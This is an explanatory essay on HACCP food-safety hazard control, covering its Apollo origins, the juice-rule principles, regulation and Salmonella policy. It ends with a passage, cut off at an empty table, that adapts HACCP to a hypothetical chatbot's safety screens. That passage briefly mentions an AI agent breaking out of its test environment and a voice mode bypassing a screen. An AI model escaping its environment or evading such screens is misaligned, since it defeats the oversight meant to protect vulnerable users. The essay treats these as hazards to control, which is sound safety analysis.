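# HACCP, the food industry's method of hazard control, as a model for managing AI risk

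## What HACCP is and how a food company draws up a plan

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP, pronounced "hassip") is a method for preventing hazards during production. A hazard is anything in a process or product that could cause harm if it isn't controlled. In food, it might be a bacterium, a toxin or a splinter of metal. A company that uses HACCP goes through its process step by step, identifies the steps where control is essential, sets a measurable limit for each and checks that these limits are met while the process runs. It then needs to rely much less on testing the finished product. NASA, the US Army and the food company Pillsbury developed the method for astronauts' food in the 1960s, and many countries now require food companies to use it. Little of its logic is specific to food, so people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have a reason to look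 at it.

### Why testing finished food was not enough

Paul Lachance led the food work at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston. Howard Bauman, a microbiologist, led Pillsbury's part of the project, and the US Army Natick Laboratories were the third partner. Vomiting or diarrhoea inside a space suit could kill an astronaut, so NASA asked for food with no pathogens. Lachance said in a 2006 interview, quoted in *Food Quality & Safety*, that nobody had asked this of the food industry before. During the early Gemini flights, his team tested finished products thoroughly and, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, destroyed batch after batch because of irregularities.

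Simple arithmetic shows why more testing would not have solved the problem. Suppose a share *p* of the packets in a batch is contaminated and an inspector opens *n* of them at random. Each packet has a chance of 1 − *p* of being clean, so all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one bad packet is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance of catching the problem, *n* has to be roughly 3 divided by *p*. That means about 60 samples if 5% of packets are contaminated and about 300 if 1% are. The food-safety specialist Frank Bryan gives both figures in *Beyond HACCP* (Food Safety Magazine, 2002). If 0.1% are contaminated, the inspector needs about 3,000 samples. An inspector who stopped at 60 would find no contamination in such a batch 94 times out of 100.

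The formula assumes a perfect test and a batch much larger than the sample. Small batches need somewhat fewer samples, but a test that destroys the food can still use up most of the batch. In a batch of 3,000 packets with three bad ones, the inspector would have to open about 1,900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. Bryan adds that laboratory results often take several days, sometimes more than a week, and nobody can correct the process until they arrive.

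### From Apollo to an international standard

The alternative came from a series of engineering reliability guidelines that the Apollo Program Office sent its contractors, starting in 1963. They were based partly on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a military procedure in which engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and trace the effects. NASA wrote the guidelines mainly for spacecraft hardware, but it also classed food as critical to the mission, so Lachance and Bauman applied them to meals. They settled on three principles: look for the points in the process where a hazard could enter, work out how to prevent or control it at each point, and monitor those points with frequent measurements. NASA required careful records of all of this. Its report on the Apollo food system charts eight critical control points.

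Bauman liked the results enough to press Pillsbury to use the method for its ordinary products. The company presented it to the rest of the industry in April 1971 at the National Conference on Food Protection in Denver, where it met with little enthusiasm. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup. The National Canners Association petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulations, and the FDA asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors. In 1973 makers of low-acid canned food became the first companies subject to HACCP rules. Over the following decades food scientists and regulators added four principles, including setting explicit limits, to the original three.

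The international reference for all seven HACCP principles is *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969), published by Codex Alimentarius, the food-standards commission of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization. Codex last revised the text in 2022.

HACCP also appears in *Risk management* (2019), a catalogue of risk assessment techniques published as ISO/IEC 31010 by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and its sister body ISO. The catalogue lists HACCP under "techniques for analysing controls", along with bow-tie analysis, a way of drawing the paths from an event's causes to its consequences with the controls along them, and layers of protection analysis, which estimates how much risk a set of controls removes. It lists FMEA, the ancestor of HACCP, under techniques for identifying risk. The responsible IEC committee's summary notes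 that HACCP can also be used for non-food processes.

This classification is fair because HACCP gives a company a disciplined way to control hazards that are already known, but very little help in discovering new ones. Codex refers companies to surveys, recalls, scientific literature and illness data for the list of hazards. Bryan warns that a HACCP team will consider only problems within its members' experience.

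### Hazard analysis on a juice line

Fruit juice is a good example because the FDA's 2001 juice rule turns each HACCP principle into a specific duty. The current text is in eCFR's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (2001), part of the US government's online code of regulations. This section uses a hypothetical company that bottles chilled apple juice in plastic litre bottles.

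Before it analyses anything, Codex asks the company for some groundwork. It assembles a team from production, maintenance, quality control and cleaning. The team describes the product and the people likely to drink it, then draws a flow diagram of every step:

apples arrive → sorting and washing → milling and pressing → pasteurising → filling → chilled storage

Someone who knows the production line then walks it on every shift to check that the diagram is accurate. If the diagram omits a pipe or a rework step, any hazard that enters there will be missing from the rest of the plan.

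In hazard analysis, the first of the seven principles, the team lists what could go wrong at each step, then decides which of those hazards are significant. Under the juice rule, a hazard belongs in the plan if a prudent processor would set up controls for it, given experience, illness data or scientific reports. The team must also judge how severe the illness or injury would be and consider hazards that arise outside the plant, including in the orchard.

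The hazards in apple juice are fairly well known, and the FDA's Michael Kashtock describes many of them in Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone* (2003). The bacteria *E. coli* O157:H7 and *Salmonella* can cause serious illness. The parasite *Cryptosporidium parvum* may withstand heat better than either. Patulin, a toxin from moulds on rotting apples, can reach unsafe levels if damaged fruit goes into the press. The FDA's action level for it is 50 parts per billion. If a dairy bottles juice on its milk equipment, milk residue can harm people with a milk allergy. The team would also list metal from a broken mill blade.

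Codex also expects the team to think about known misuse. Its example is a soup mix that is meant to be cooked but that many people stir uncooked into a dip for chips.

Most of what keeps a food plant safe never enters the HACCP plan. Codex calls the general measures *prerequisite programmes*, and they have to be working before HACCP can do any good. The juice rule names eight areas for them:

- safe water
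- clean equipment and other surfaces that touch food
- separation of raw from processed product
- hand-washing and toilet facilities
- protection of food from lubricants, cleaning agents and other contaminants
- labelling and storage of toxic compounds
- the health of employees
- exclusion of pests

A processor has to monitor these conditions and keep records of them, but may leave them out of the plan itself. In a plant that handles both milk and juice, for example, the cleaning programme would normally deal with milk residue. This division keeps the plan short enough for people to follow, but it also lets companies leave out operations that belong in it. Bryan complained in Food Safety Magazine that some plants had relabelled critical operations, including the rapid cooling of cooked food, as prerequisites to reduce monitoring and paperwork, until the only critical control point left was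 the metal detector, which monitors itself.

### Choosing the control points and setting limits

A critical control point is a step at which control can be applied and is essential to prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. To find these steps (principle 2), Codex Alimentarius offers four questions for each significant hazard at each step. The first is whether general hygiene can control the hazard well enough at that step. If it can, the step is not a critical control point. If it can't, the second question is whether the step has a specific control for the hazard. If it has none, the team looks at later steps. If it has one, the third question is whether a later step will deal with the hazard, in which case that later step is the critical control point. If no later step will, the fourth question is whether this step can. If it can, it is a critical control point.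 If it can't, the company goes back and changes the step, the process or the product.

On the apple line, washing removes some bacteria, but the pasteuriser comes later and kills far more, so the pasteuriser is the control point. Patulin is different. Heat leaves much of it intact, so the company has to keep bad apples out at the start. Metal needs a detector after the last machine that could shed it. The resulting plan might look like this, with invented limits:

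| Critical control point | Hazard | Critical limit | Monitoring | If the limit is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and sorting | Patulin | Tree-picked apples only; no visible rot after sorting | Supplier's statement for each delivery; sorter watches the belt | Reject the load or sort it again |
| Pasteuriser | *E. coli* O157:H7, *Salmonella*, *Cryptosporidium* | At least 72 °C for at least 15 seconds | Continuous record of temperature and flow | Stop filling, hold the juice, heat it again |
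| Metal detector after filling | Metal from mill blades | Every bottle passes a working detector | Test piece through the detector every hour | Hold and rescan every bottle since the last good test |

Another company's table would look different. Ocean Spray's control points for cranberry sauce include berry washing, filtration, metal detection, heat treatment and acidity checks. General Mills makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three North American plants and has a separate HACCP plan for each, according to NASA.

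The critical limit (principle 3) is the measurable value that separates safe from unsafe operation. Workers cannot see bacteria dying, so the company measures temperature and time. It needs evidence that the values it chooses kill as many bacteria as it intends, and gathering that evidence is called validation. Instead of running its own experiments, a small company can use published studies or the heating times and temperatures that the FDA recommends, which are slightly more severe for apple juice because of *Cryptosporidium*.

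The juice rule's section on process controls requires processors to reduce dangerous microbes by 5 logs. One log is a tenfold cut, so a 5-log reduction leaves one microbe in 100,000. The reduction has to hold for the whole shelf life of the juice, even under moderately poor storage. According to FDA's *Juice Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point Hazards and Controls Guidance* (2004), the processor must achieve it for the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur in the juice, in a single facility, just before or after packaging. The treatment has to act on the juice itself, except that citrus processors may count treatments of the fruit's surface if they use clean, undamaged, tree-picked fruit and regularly test the juice.

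A 5-log reduction is a proportion, and what it leaves behind depends on what went in. Assume raw juice with 1,000 pathogens per litre. After treatment the average is

1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 per litre

so about one litre bottle in 100 still holds a living pathogen. With 10 per litre at the start it would be one bottle in 10,000. With 100,000 per litre the average would be one per bottle, and nearly two-thirds of the bottles would hold at least one. The company therefore cannot neglect washing and sorting merely because neither counts as a control point for bacteria: the pasteuriser delivers safe juice only if the fruit comes in reasonably clean. Nor could end-product testing easily make up for dirty fruit. Finding the one bad bottle in 100 with 95% confidence would take about 300 samples per batch.

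### Monitoring and corrective action

Monitoring (principle 4) means scheduled measurement at the control point. Codex prefers physical and chemical measurements to microbiological ones because they are quick. It also prefers continuous measurement to spot checks wherever the equipment allows it. A continuous record shows drift, so if the pasteuriser loses a fraction of a degree each day, the operator can adjust it before the temperature falls below the limit.

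With spot checks, the interval decides how much product a failure puts in doubt. If a check fails, the company knows only that the process was within its limits at the last good check. It has to treat everything since then as suspect:

juice to hold = production rate × time since the last good check

If the line runs at 5,000 litres an hour and is checked every four hours, the company can have to hold 20,000 litres after one failure. Checking every 15 minutes reduces that to 1,250 litres. If the company relied on a laboratory culture that took two ten-hour working days, 100,000 litres would be in question by the time the result came back, and some of that would probably be in shops. More frequent checks require more labour or instruments but reduce storage, waste and recalls, and the company can work out this trade-off before it writes the interval into its plan.

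Corrective action (principle 5) covers both the process and the product. The company has to restore the temperature, find out why it fell, and decide what happens to the affected juice. The juice rule allows a company to write these steps down in advance and name who is responsible for them. If it has no suitable plan for the failure, it must set the affected juice aside, have a qualified person judge whether it is fit to sell, keep any unsafe juice off the market, correct the cause, and have a trained person check whether the HACCP plan needs changing. Underheated juice can often go through the pasteuriser again, but reprocessing can't fix every failure. Codex gives the example of food containing staphylococcal toxin, which the company may have to destroy.

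### Verification and records

Verification (principle 6) consists of checks, beyond routine monitoring, that staff are following the plan and that the plan works. These checks are meant to catch problems that monitoring can miss. For example, if the thermometer reads three degrees high, the record shows 72 °C when the juice is only at 69 °C, so the company could sell unsafe juice even though its records meet every limit. Under Codex, someone other than the person doing the monitoring should carry out the checks.

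Under the juice rule, a processor must calibrate its instruments, check consumer complaints for signs of a missed hazard, and have a trained person review the monitoring and corrective-action records within seven days. That deadline is fairly loose for a chilled product, because a US processor could comply and still find a bad reading after customers had drunk the juice. Codex describes companies reviewing HACCP records before they release the food. The processor must also validate the whole plan within its first year, then at least annually, and again whenever a relevant change occurs. The rule's examples include new ingredients, packaging and computer software.

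Testing the finished product has a smaller role here. It is optional for most juice, but citrus processors who rely on surface treatment must test for generic *E. coli*, a harmless indicator that the process may have failed. The advisory committee that proposed this to the FDA said explicitly that such tests are for verifying the process, not for deciding whether each batch may ship. A handful of samples can reveal that a process has gone badly wrong, but can't establish that an individual batch is safe.

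Records (principle 7) document how the company applies the other principles. Without them, an inspector who visits for one day would know only how the plant ran that day. Under the juice rule, staff must record the actual reading, since a tick in a box would not show how close the process came to its limit. They must enter it when they observe it, with the date, the time and their signature or initials. The company also keeps its hazard analysis, so that an outsider can see which hazards it considered and why it left some out.

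### Whether a control point must eliminate the hazard

Dean Cliver, professor emeritus of food safety at the University of California, Davis, argued in *HACCP Is Dead*, a March 2010 column for the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT), that a weaker definition of the critical control point had ruined HACCP. In the space programme, he wrote, a critical control point prevented or eliminated the hazard, usually by irradiation if heating was not enough. If the team could find no adequate control point for a food, it was not taken on the mission. Regulators later required a control point for every identified hazard, including those that companies could not eliminate, so the definition was widened to include "reduce to an acceptable level". Cliver thought this worked until the next outbreak and left HACCP "a fashionable, hollow acronym". He wanted raw ground beef and poultry to be irradiated, which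 he considered the only sure way to eliminate their pathogens, and he blamed activists and timid regulators for the absence of irradiated meat from supermarkets.

The change he objected to happened in the late 1980s, according to WATTAgNet, a poultry-industry news site, when the International Commission on Microbiological Specifications for Foods added the words about an acceptable level. The US juice rule has since gone further. Its definition of a critical control point mentions only reducing a hazard to an acceptable level, not preventing or eliminating it.

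Raw chicken illustrates the case for the looser wording. A conventional poultry plant has no step that kills every pathogen, so the meat isn't safe until someone cooks it. Under the strict definition, the plant would have no critical control point for *Salmonella*, and the meat would have to be irradiated, taken off the market or left outside HACCP. NASA could simply stop serving a food, but a country can't do so as easily. Chilling and antimicrobial sprays still reduce the danger, and a company that sets limits for them and monitors them is better placed than one that does neither. Bryan, who was tough on the industry, accepted from the outset that zero risk does not exist and that some control points only reduce or delay a hazard.

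The juice arithmetic further weakens the strict view. Heat treatment kills a proportion of the microbes present, so some survive if there are enough at the start. The pasteurisation of milk, which Cliver counted as true elimination, is therefore a very large reduction applied to a fairly clean raw material, and it differs only in degree from the control points he dismissed.

He does seem right about the word "acceptable". Codex Alimentarius defines an acceptable level as one at or below which people consider the food safe for its intended use, but it leaves others to set the number. The FDA set one for juice, a five-log reduction, so it is clear whether a processor has met it. Where no authority has set a figure, a company can call whatever its equipment achieves acceptable, and it is not under the pressure to redesign the product that the Apollo contractors faced. Bryan complained that most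 decision trees of his day did not make the user state whether a control point eliminates the hazard, prevents it or merely reduces it. A plan that states this, with a figure for the reduction, at least lets a reader see how much danger remains.

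## How governments require HACCP and what it has achieved

A government that requires HACCP makes each company analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it, but leaves most of the plan's contents to the company. This approach is called management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) explains when it makes sense and how firms are likely to respond, using food safety, chemical accidents and pollution prevention as cases.

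### When it makes sense to regulate the plan

A government can regulate how a firm plans, what it does, or what results it produces. For apple juice, technology-based regulation might prescribe a particular pasteuriser, and performance-based regulation might cap the number of bacteria in a bottle. Management-based regulation requires the company to identify its own hazards and decide how to control them.

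Prescribing technology works best if firms are alike and their methods change slowly, because one good solution then suits nearly all of them. Requiring a result works if the government can measure that result cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer argue that if neither condition holds, the government should consider intervening at the planning stage, since firms know far more about their own processes than it does.

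HACCP suits the food industry because contamination is hard to detect and companies differ greatly. US meat inspectors traditionally relied on sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which can't detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but they are sometimes too slow for perishable food, and contamination varies even within a single lot. Companies differ even within a narrow industry such as juice. When the FDA issued its juice rule, it remarked that no two processors use the same ingredients, techniques and facilities. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which regulates meat and poultry, oversees products ranging from raw ground beef to meat-topped pizza.

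Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the same conditions make the regulator's job harder. A government that can neither measure the result nor identify the right equipment will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Governments often mix the approaches. The FDA's 5-log requirement for juice, for instance, is a performance standard inside a management-based rule.

### Why a company might prefer not to look for hazards

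Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model of a firm's incentives. The firm first decides whether to pay for an analysis of its risks. It then learns what the recommended measures would cost or save and decides whether to carry them out.

Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that the analysis will turn up an improvement worth $1 million to it, and a 90% chance that it will turn up nothing worth doing. The analysis is then worth

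0.1 × $1 million = $100,000

and the company will pay for it voluntarily if it costs less than that. Now suppose the government can force companies to act on what they find. There is also a 10% chance that the analysis will reveal a measure that benefits the public but costs the company $2 million. The expected value becomes

(0.1 × $1 million) − (0.1 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The company would now refuse the analysis even if it were free, and the public would lose the improvement the company would have made willingly. So a government that enforces only the implementation of plans can end up with fewer plans.

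Enforcing only the planning has the opposite weakness, which is that the company can do the analysis and then shelve the $2 million measure. This approach can still work where many of the measures firms identify pay for themselves. A Massachusetts law requires firms to plan reductions in their use of toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities had still carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

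Coglianese and Lazer doubt that food companies have enough reason to write hazard control plans or carry them out on their own. A company known to make people ill will not last long, but investigators often can't trace an illness to a particular plant, so the company responsible escapes much of the consequences. They conclude that the government has to enforce both planning and implementation.

The penalties must also be large enough. If the analysis in the example costs $50,000, the expected penalty must exceed $150,000 for skipping it and $2 million for ignoring the expensive measure. If inspectors would catch only one in ten companies that ignore the measure, the fine must exceed $20 million.

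A company can also write a plan that looks complete but leaves out the hazard that is expensive to control, which is cheaper than open refusal. Companies are allowed to write their own plans mainly because they are experts on their own processes, but that expertise also helps them predict which hazards an inspector is unlikely to notice. The regulator therefore needs people who can judge the hazard analysis itself.

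### How the regulator can check

More specific rules are harder to evade. Massachusetts requires little more than a good-faith effort to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, which leaves inspectors with little to enforce. By contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that operating procedures must cover, from initial start-up to equipment inspections. But specific rules also leave firms less freedom to choose cheaper or better methods. For food, the FDA compromises by combining a fairly general binding rule with detailed guidance, which companies may depart from if they can show scientifically that their alternative works. Companies might still treat the guidance as binding to be safe.

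The regulator can also review plans before companies use them. In 2003 Canada required this of fish processors and the United States didn't, a difference Coglianese and Lazer attribute to the FDA's smaller resources. Early review is most useful where nobody can specify in advance what a good plan contains, or where companies are likely to treat planning as a formality. Later inspections are still necessary, because a company can get a good plan approved and then ignore it.

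How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are looking for. An annual visit is enough to confirm that a company has installed a refrigerator, but it reveals much less about whether staff clean the equipment every night, since they may clean it only when an inspector is present. USDA inspectors work in meat plants continuously, while the FDA was visiting fish processors about once a year.

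Private auditors can add to this capacity, and those who specialise in one kind of plant may understand it better than a generalist government inspector. If audits are voluntary, the regulator can also concentrate on companies that avoid them. But the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. The regulator then has to check whether the company complied and, if it didn't, whether the auditor should have noticed.

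### Numerical standards and the Supreme Beef ruling

Numerical standards for the product give inspectors a firmer basis for enforcement. When the USDA required meat and poultry plants to adopt HACCP in 1996, it also introduced performance standards for *Salmonella*, the first of their kind. They covered seven product categories: broiler chickens, market hogs, cows and bulls, steers and heifers, ground beef, ground chicken, and ground turkey.

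The ground beef standard led to a court case. In *Supreme Beef Processors v. US Department of Agriculture* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled that the *Salmonella* standards exceeded the department's legal authority because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the processor. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the court based its ruling on the wording of the statute, not on HACCP.

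A grinder can run a clean plant and still fail the test because of its supplier, so the court's concern is understandable. But people who eat the beef are in equal danger wherever the bacteria came from, and the grinder is in a better position than they are to demand cleaner meat. A standard for the finished product puts pressure on the whole supply chain. A standard that counts only the contamination each plant adds is fairer to the plant, but the regulator would have to test the meat both when it arrives and when it leaves.

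### How well companies complied

Early compliance was poor. In 2000 and 2001 the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant HACCP violations in 44 of them and incomplete hazard analyses in 42, according to a 2002 report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), which Coglianese and Lazer cite. The 47 plants were slightly less than 1% of those the department inspects, and the violation rate elsewhere could have been lower if the department had picked plants it was already worried about.

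Incomplete hazard analyses are what the incentive model predicts, but they don't prove that companies were hiding anything. The rule was new, and many plants may have lacked the expertise. Either way, a gap in the hazard analysis is serious, because the company will set no limit for a hazard it has left out, and its monitoring records can still look perfect.

USDA inspectors in the plants could not easily find such gaps, because they could check whether a company was following its plan but generally not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices told the GAO that they might need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas. The department also had no uniform criteria for recognising repeat violations, which are harder to identify under HACCP than under uniform rules because each plant has its own plan.

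FDA inspectors typically examined one product line per visit to a fish processor. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could review only the paperwork. Three years after the seafood rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it. One legal critic warned that companies had little reason not to falsify their records, particularly since employees who exposed falsification had no special protection.

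Records are more credible if the regulator occasionally takes its own measurements. The USDA has expanded its own testing since a 2024 outbreak of the bacterium *Listeria* linked to the deli-meat company Boar's Head. According to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS to Roll Out Listeria Environmental Sampling Program Nationwide at RTE Facilities*, in the 2026 fiscal year the department tried out a programme of sampling inside plants that make ready-to-eat food, and it is extending the programme nationwide.

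### Whether food became safer

Many plants performed better than their paperwork suggests, or at least improved. The USDA compared *Salmonella* tests from before and after HACCP and found reductions of roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that the combined incidence of illness from seven bacteria it tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. The FDA also saw better sanitary practices at seafood plants.

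Coglianese and Lazer call this evidence limited, because none of it includes a control group. Food companies, restaurants and home cooks could have become more careful in those years for other reasons. The illness figure also includes infections from food that was not yet subject to HACCP and from sources other than food. Some of the reductions in contamination did not last. By 2006 USDA was reporting that the number of positive samples from broiler chickens had been rising since 2002.

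The evidence on the juice rule is better. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, applied a method called difference-in-differences to CDC data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. The method compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. For example, if illnesses from juice fell by 30% and those in the comparison group fell by 10%, the method would attribute only 20 percentage points of the fall to the rule. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

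The method assumes that, without the rule, illnesses in the two groups would have followed the same trend. If juice companies had started pasteurising for some other reason, such as bad publicity, the estimate would overstate the rule's effect. The method still provides much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. HACCP would also plausibly do especially well for juice, because the FDA gave companies a numerical target and they had a treatment that kills nearly all the bacteria, while raw poultry plants had no comparable treatment.

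### From critical control points to preventive controls

Most other food under the FDA's authority had no HACCP requirement until the Food Safety Modernization Act became law in January 2011. The FDA issued the first main rules in 2015, and larger companies had to comply from September 2016. Companies must now have a written food safety plan with a hazard analysis and "preventive controls". Juice and seafood remain under their own HACCP rules, and meat and poultry remain under the USDA's.

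Preventive controls are a broader category than critical control points, and they don't all need a critical limit. For example, a bakery that makes biscuits with and without peanuts can list the cleaning of shared equipment as a preventive control, although no single temperature or time separates safe cleaning from unsafe. Under classic HACCP, this cleaning would normally be a prerequisite programme outside the plan. Bringing such controls into the plan partly answers Bryan's complaint that companies moved important operations out of their plans to avoid monitoring them.

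The law also makes companies check their suppliers' safety programmes, so customers with a commercial interest in the results do much of the checking. Some other requirements are looser than under HACCP. Companies have to review their plans every three years instead of every year, and they can fix minor problems without the paperwork of a formal corrective action. The FDA thought that some companies had been avoiding small improvements because the records might be used against them in court. This is a smaller case of the $2 million problem, in which companies record less because they expect to pay for what they record.

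### Salmonella in 2025 and 2026

Raw poultry remains the hardest case for HACCP. The *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry*, from the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), gives the US government's ten-year targets for *Salmonella* infections. The target was 6.8 infections per 100,000 people for 2010 and 11.4 for 2020, but the actual rate averaged 15.8 between 2010 and 2017. The target for 2030 is fewer than 11.5 domestically acquired infections per 100,000, and the rate in 2024 was 15.2.

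*Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections*, a 2026 CDC analysis by Tierney, Louis and colleagues, found that the overall incidence of Salmonella infections was stable from 2004 to 2024. The estimates rose from 13.3 to 15.6 per 100,000, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. Diagnosis changed a great deal in this period. Laboratories used to grow the bacterium from a patient's sample, but many now use faster tests for its genetic material or proteins, which detect more of the mild cases that doctors used to miss. Infections confirmed by growing the bacterium fell by about 9% between 2006–2014 and 2015–2023. Prevention may therefore have achieved more than the flat total suggests, though probably not enough to meet the targets.

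Illness totals are also a crude measure of what happens in food plants. *CDC declares end to Salmonella outbreak traced to backyard flocks* (Beach, 2026) reports that 1,253 people caught *Salmonella* in an outbreak that investigators traced to poultry kept at home, which no company's HACCP plan covers.

Contamination figures have the opposite problem, since they can improve without making people much safer. Farm Forward's *Salmonella Risk in the U.S. Poultry Industry* (2026), from a group that campaigns against factory farming, notes that *Salmonella* contamination of poultry has fallen without a corresponding fall in human illness, and that some of the most dangerous strains persist. The group has an interest in this conclusion, but the general point is sound. A test that reports only whether *Salmonella* is present counts a few cells of a fairly harmless strain the same as a heavy load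 of a dangerous one, so a plant can improve its score by eliminating the strains that are easiest to remove.

To deal with this, the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) considered in 2022 making poultry plants treat *Salmonella* on incoming birds as a hazard that is reasonably likely to occur, which suggests that plants had some room to conclude otherwise. It also considered requiring tests of each flock on arrival. The formal proposal of August 2024 set no *Salmonella* threshold for incoming birds, because the research didn't support one and small producers said the burden would be overwhelming. Instead, it would have made certain raw chicken and turkey products legally adulterated if they contained *Salmonella* above set levels and of particular strains. It would also have required plants to sample carcasses at two points in the process and send the results to the government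 electronically.

FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025 after receiving 7,089 comments, most of them from organised letter-writing campaigns. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists the most common subjects, which included the choice of levels and strains, the scientific basis, the cost to small companies and the agency's legal authority to set such standards, which had also been at issue in *Supreme Beef* 24 years earlier.

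The older standards remain in place. Under them, FSIS sorts plants into three categories based on 52 weeks of samples, according to its *Constituent Update* (2026) for February. The USDA held a public meeting on a new approach in January 2026, and in June it announced a voluntary pilot for raw poultry plants. A plant can join by measuring *Salmonella* at successive points along its line, which the agency calls biomapping, or by adding a validated critical control point for *Salmonella* to its HACCP plan. For the second option, FSIS asks the plant to provide scientific evidence that the treatment works under stated conditions and to show that it can achieve those conditions on its own line, according to the *Constituent Update* (2026) for July.

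In return, plants can apply to do less of the required routine sampling. FSIS will also consider rating them over a shorter period, between 13 and 52 weeks according to *FSIS launches Salmonella biomapping pilot for poultry processing establishments* (NCC Washington Report, 2026), from the chicken industry's trade association. With a shorter period, a plant's rating would reflect improvement or deterioration sooner but rest on fewer samples. If FSIS took one sample a week from a plant where 10% of carcasses carry *Salmonella*, the plant would have about a 25% chance of no positive samples over 13 weeks and about a 0.4% chance over 52 weeks.

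Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, objects in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is* that the pilot collects data without deciding anything. He is right that it sets no limit on what a plant may sell, but the data could help the agency defend a limit if it later decides to propose one. ProFood World's *FSIS Shifts Salmonella Testing Toward Quantification* reported in August 2026 that the agency wants to measure the amount of *Salmonella* and focus on the most dangerous strains, much as the withdrawn proposal would have done.

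It will need reliable tests for this. In 2024 FSIS set a limit of one colony-forming unit (roughly one living bacterium) per gram for one product, raw breaded stuffed chicken. By June 2026, according to The Daily Intake's *Consumer Reports Requests USDA to Release Information Regarding Salmonella Testing* (2026), the USDA judged that test methods it had once accepted were unsatisfactory because they gave too many false positives, especially at low levels of contamination.

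## Drawing up a HACCP plan for an AI system

Nobody appears to have published a complete HACCP plan for an AI system. Most work on HACCP and AI is about using AI in food companies. For example, *Can ChatGPT Reflect Professional HACCP Judgments?* concludes that ChatGPT-4.1 should not replace professionals in choosing control points or setting limits. However, several publications propose parts of a plan for AI, and one considered HACCP for this purpose but rejected it.

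### Published proposals

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for techniques that AI developers could use to assess catastrophic risks. They started with the ISO/IEC 31010 catalogue, added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten from more than 100. They left out HACCP because it may be too simple for catastrophes that arise from complex interactions between events, and because it covers treating risks as well as assessing them.

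The second reason concerns only the review's scope. The first is a serious objection, but it is weaker for a narrower hazard, such as a chatbot giving a harmful answer to someone at risk of self-harm. A company can diagram and control the sequence of steps that produces that answer.

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, is the proposal closest to HACCP in structure. It lists AI hazards by the stage of development or use at which they arise. Developers check the list as they build the system and document evidence that they have reduced each hazard to a tolerable level. Overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data, can be measured, but some of the other hazards can't. For "poor model design choices", the suggested control is for developers to write down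 their reasons. A food company would put many of the items on this list in its prerequisite programmes, because they have no natural critical limit.

Medicine offers templates for individual control points. The pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE proposes seven layers of control for language models in drug manufacturing, including checks on the model's inputs and outputs. In *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, everything the AI writes remains a draft until it passes a safety screen and a clinician approves it.

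The nearest precedent that uses HACCP by name is Bert Hubert's essay *Cybersecurity Is Like Food Safety*, which calls for a "digital HACCP" but does not work out a plan. His example is a rule that hot food must stay at 57 °C or above, with a check every four hours. A kitchen that doesn't measure the temperature breaks the rule even if the food is hot enough, unless it labels the food with a discard time. Hubert notes that food companies can't escape HACCP by saying their process is too complex to monitor. He assumes that they therefore design processes they can monitor, which would be a demanding standard for AI developers.

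### From training data to the user

Take a hypothetical company whose chatbot holds 1 million conversations a day, 1,000 of them with users at risk of self-harm. All the figures for the chatbot and its safeguards are assumptions. The flow diagram might look like this:

training data → training → fine-tuning → testing → release → user's message → message screen → draft answer → answer screen → user → monitoring and updates

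The two screens are programs that look for signs of danger, one in the user's message and the other in the model's draft reply. A real diagram would need more detail. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists fifteen stages, including data labelling, security testing and the connection of outside tools. As in a juice plant, someone has to check the diagram against the real system. It might omit a voice mode that bypasses the message screen, just as a plant's diagram might omit a pipe. An AI agent that might break out of its test environment would need control points before release, but this chatbot can only exchange text.

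The hazard analysis begins with the people likely to use the product, who include teenagers and people in crisis. The chatbot could give information that makes self-harm easier, encourage a user's despair, or miss the danger and offer no help. It could also overreact and cut off someone who only wanted to talk about a bad day. The analysis should also cover known misuse, such as presenting a dangerous request as research for a novel.

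In this plan, the answer is the product, and the model is the machine that makes it. Removing harmful texts from the training data and fine-tuning the model to respond with care both reduce the number of bad answers, much as washing apples reduces the bacteria that reach the pasteuriser. Neither step is a critical control point under the Codex questions, because the later screens deal with the same hazard. The screens are critical control points, and so is the release of a new version, since an update could weaken the screens.

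| Critical control point | Hazard | Critical limit | Monitoring | If the limit is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
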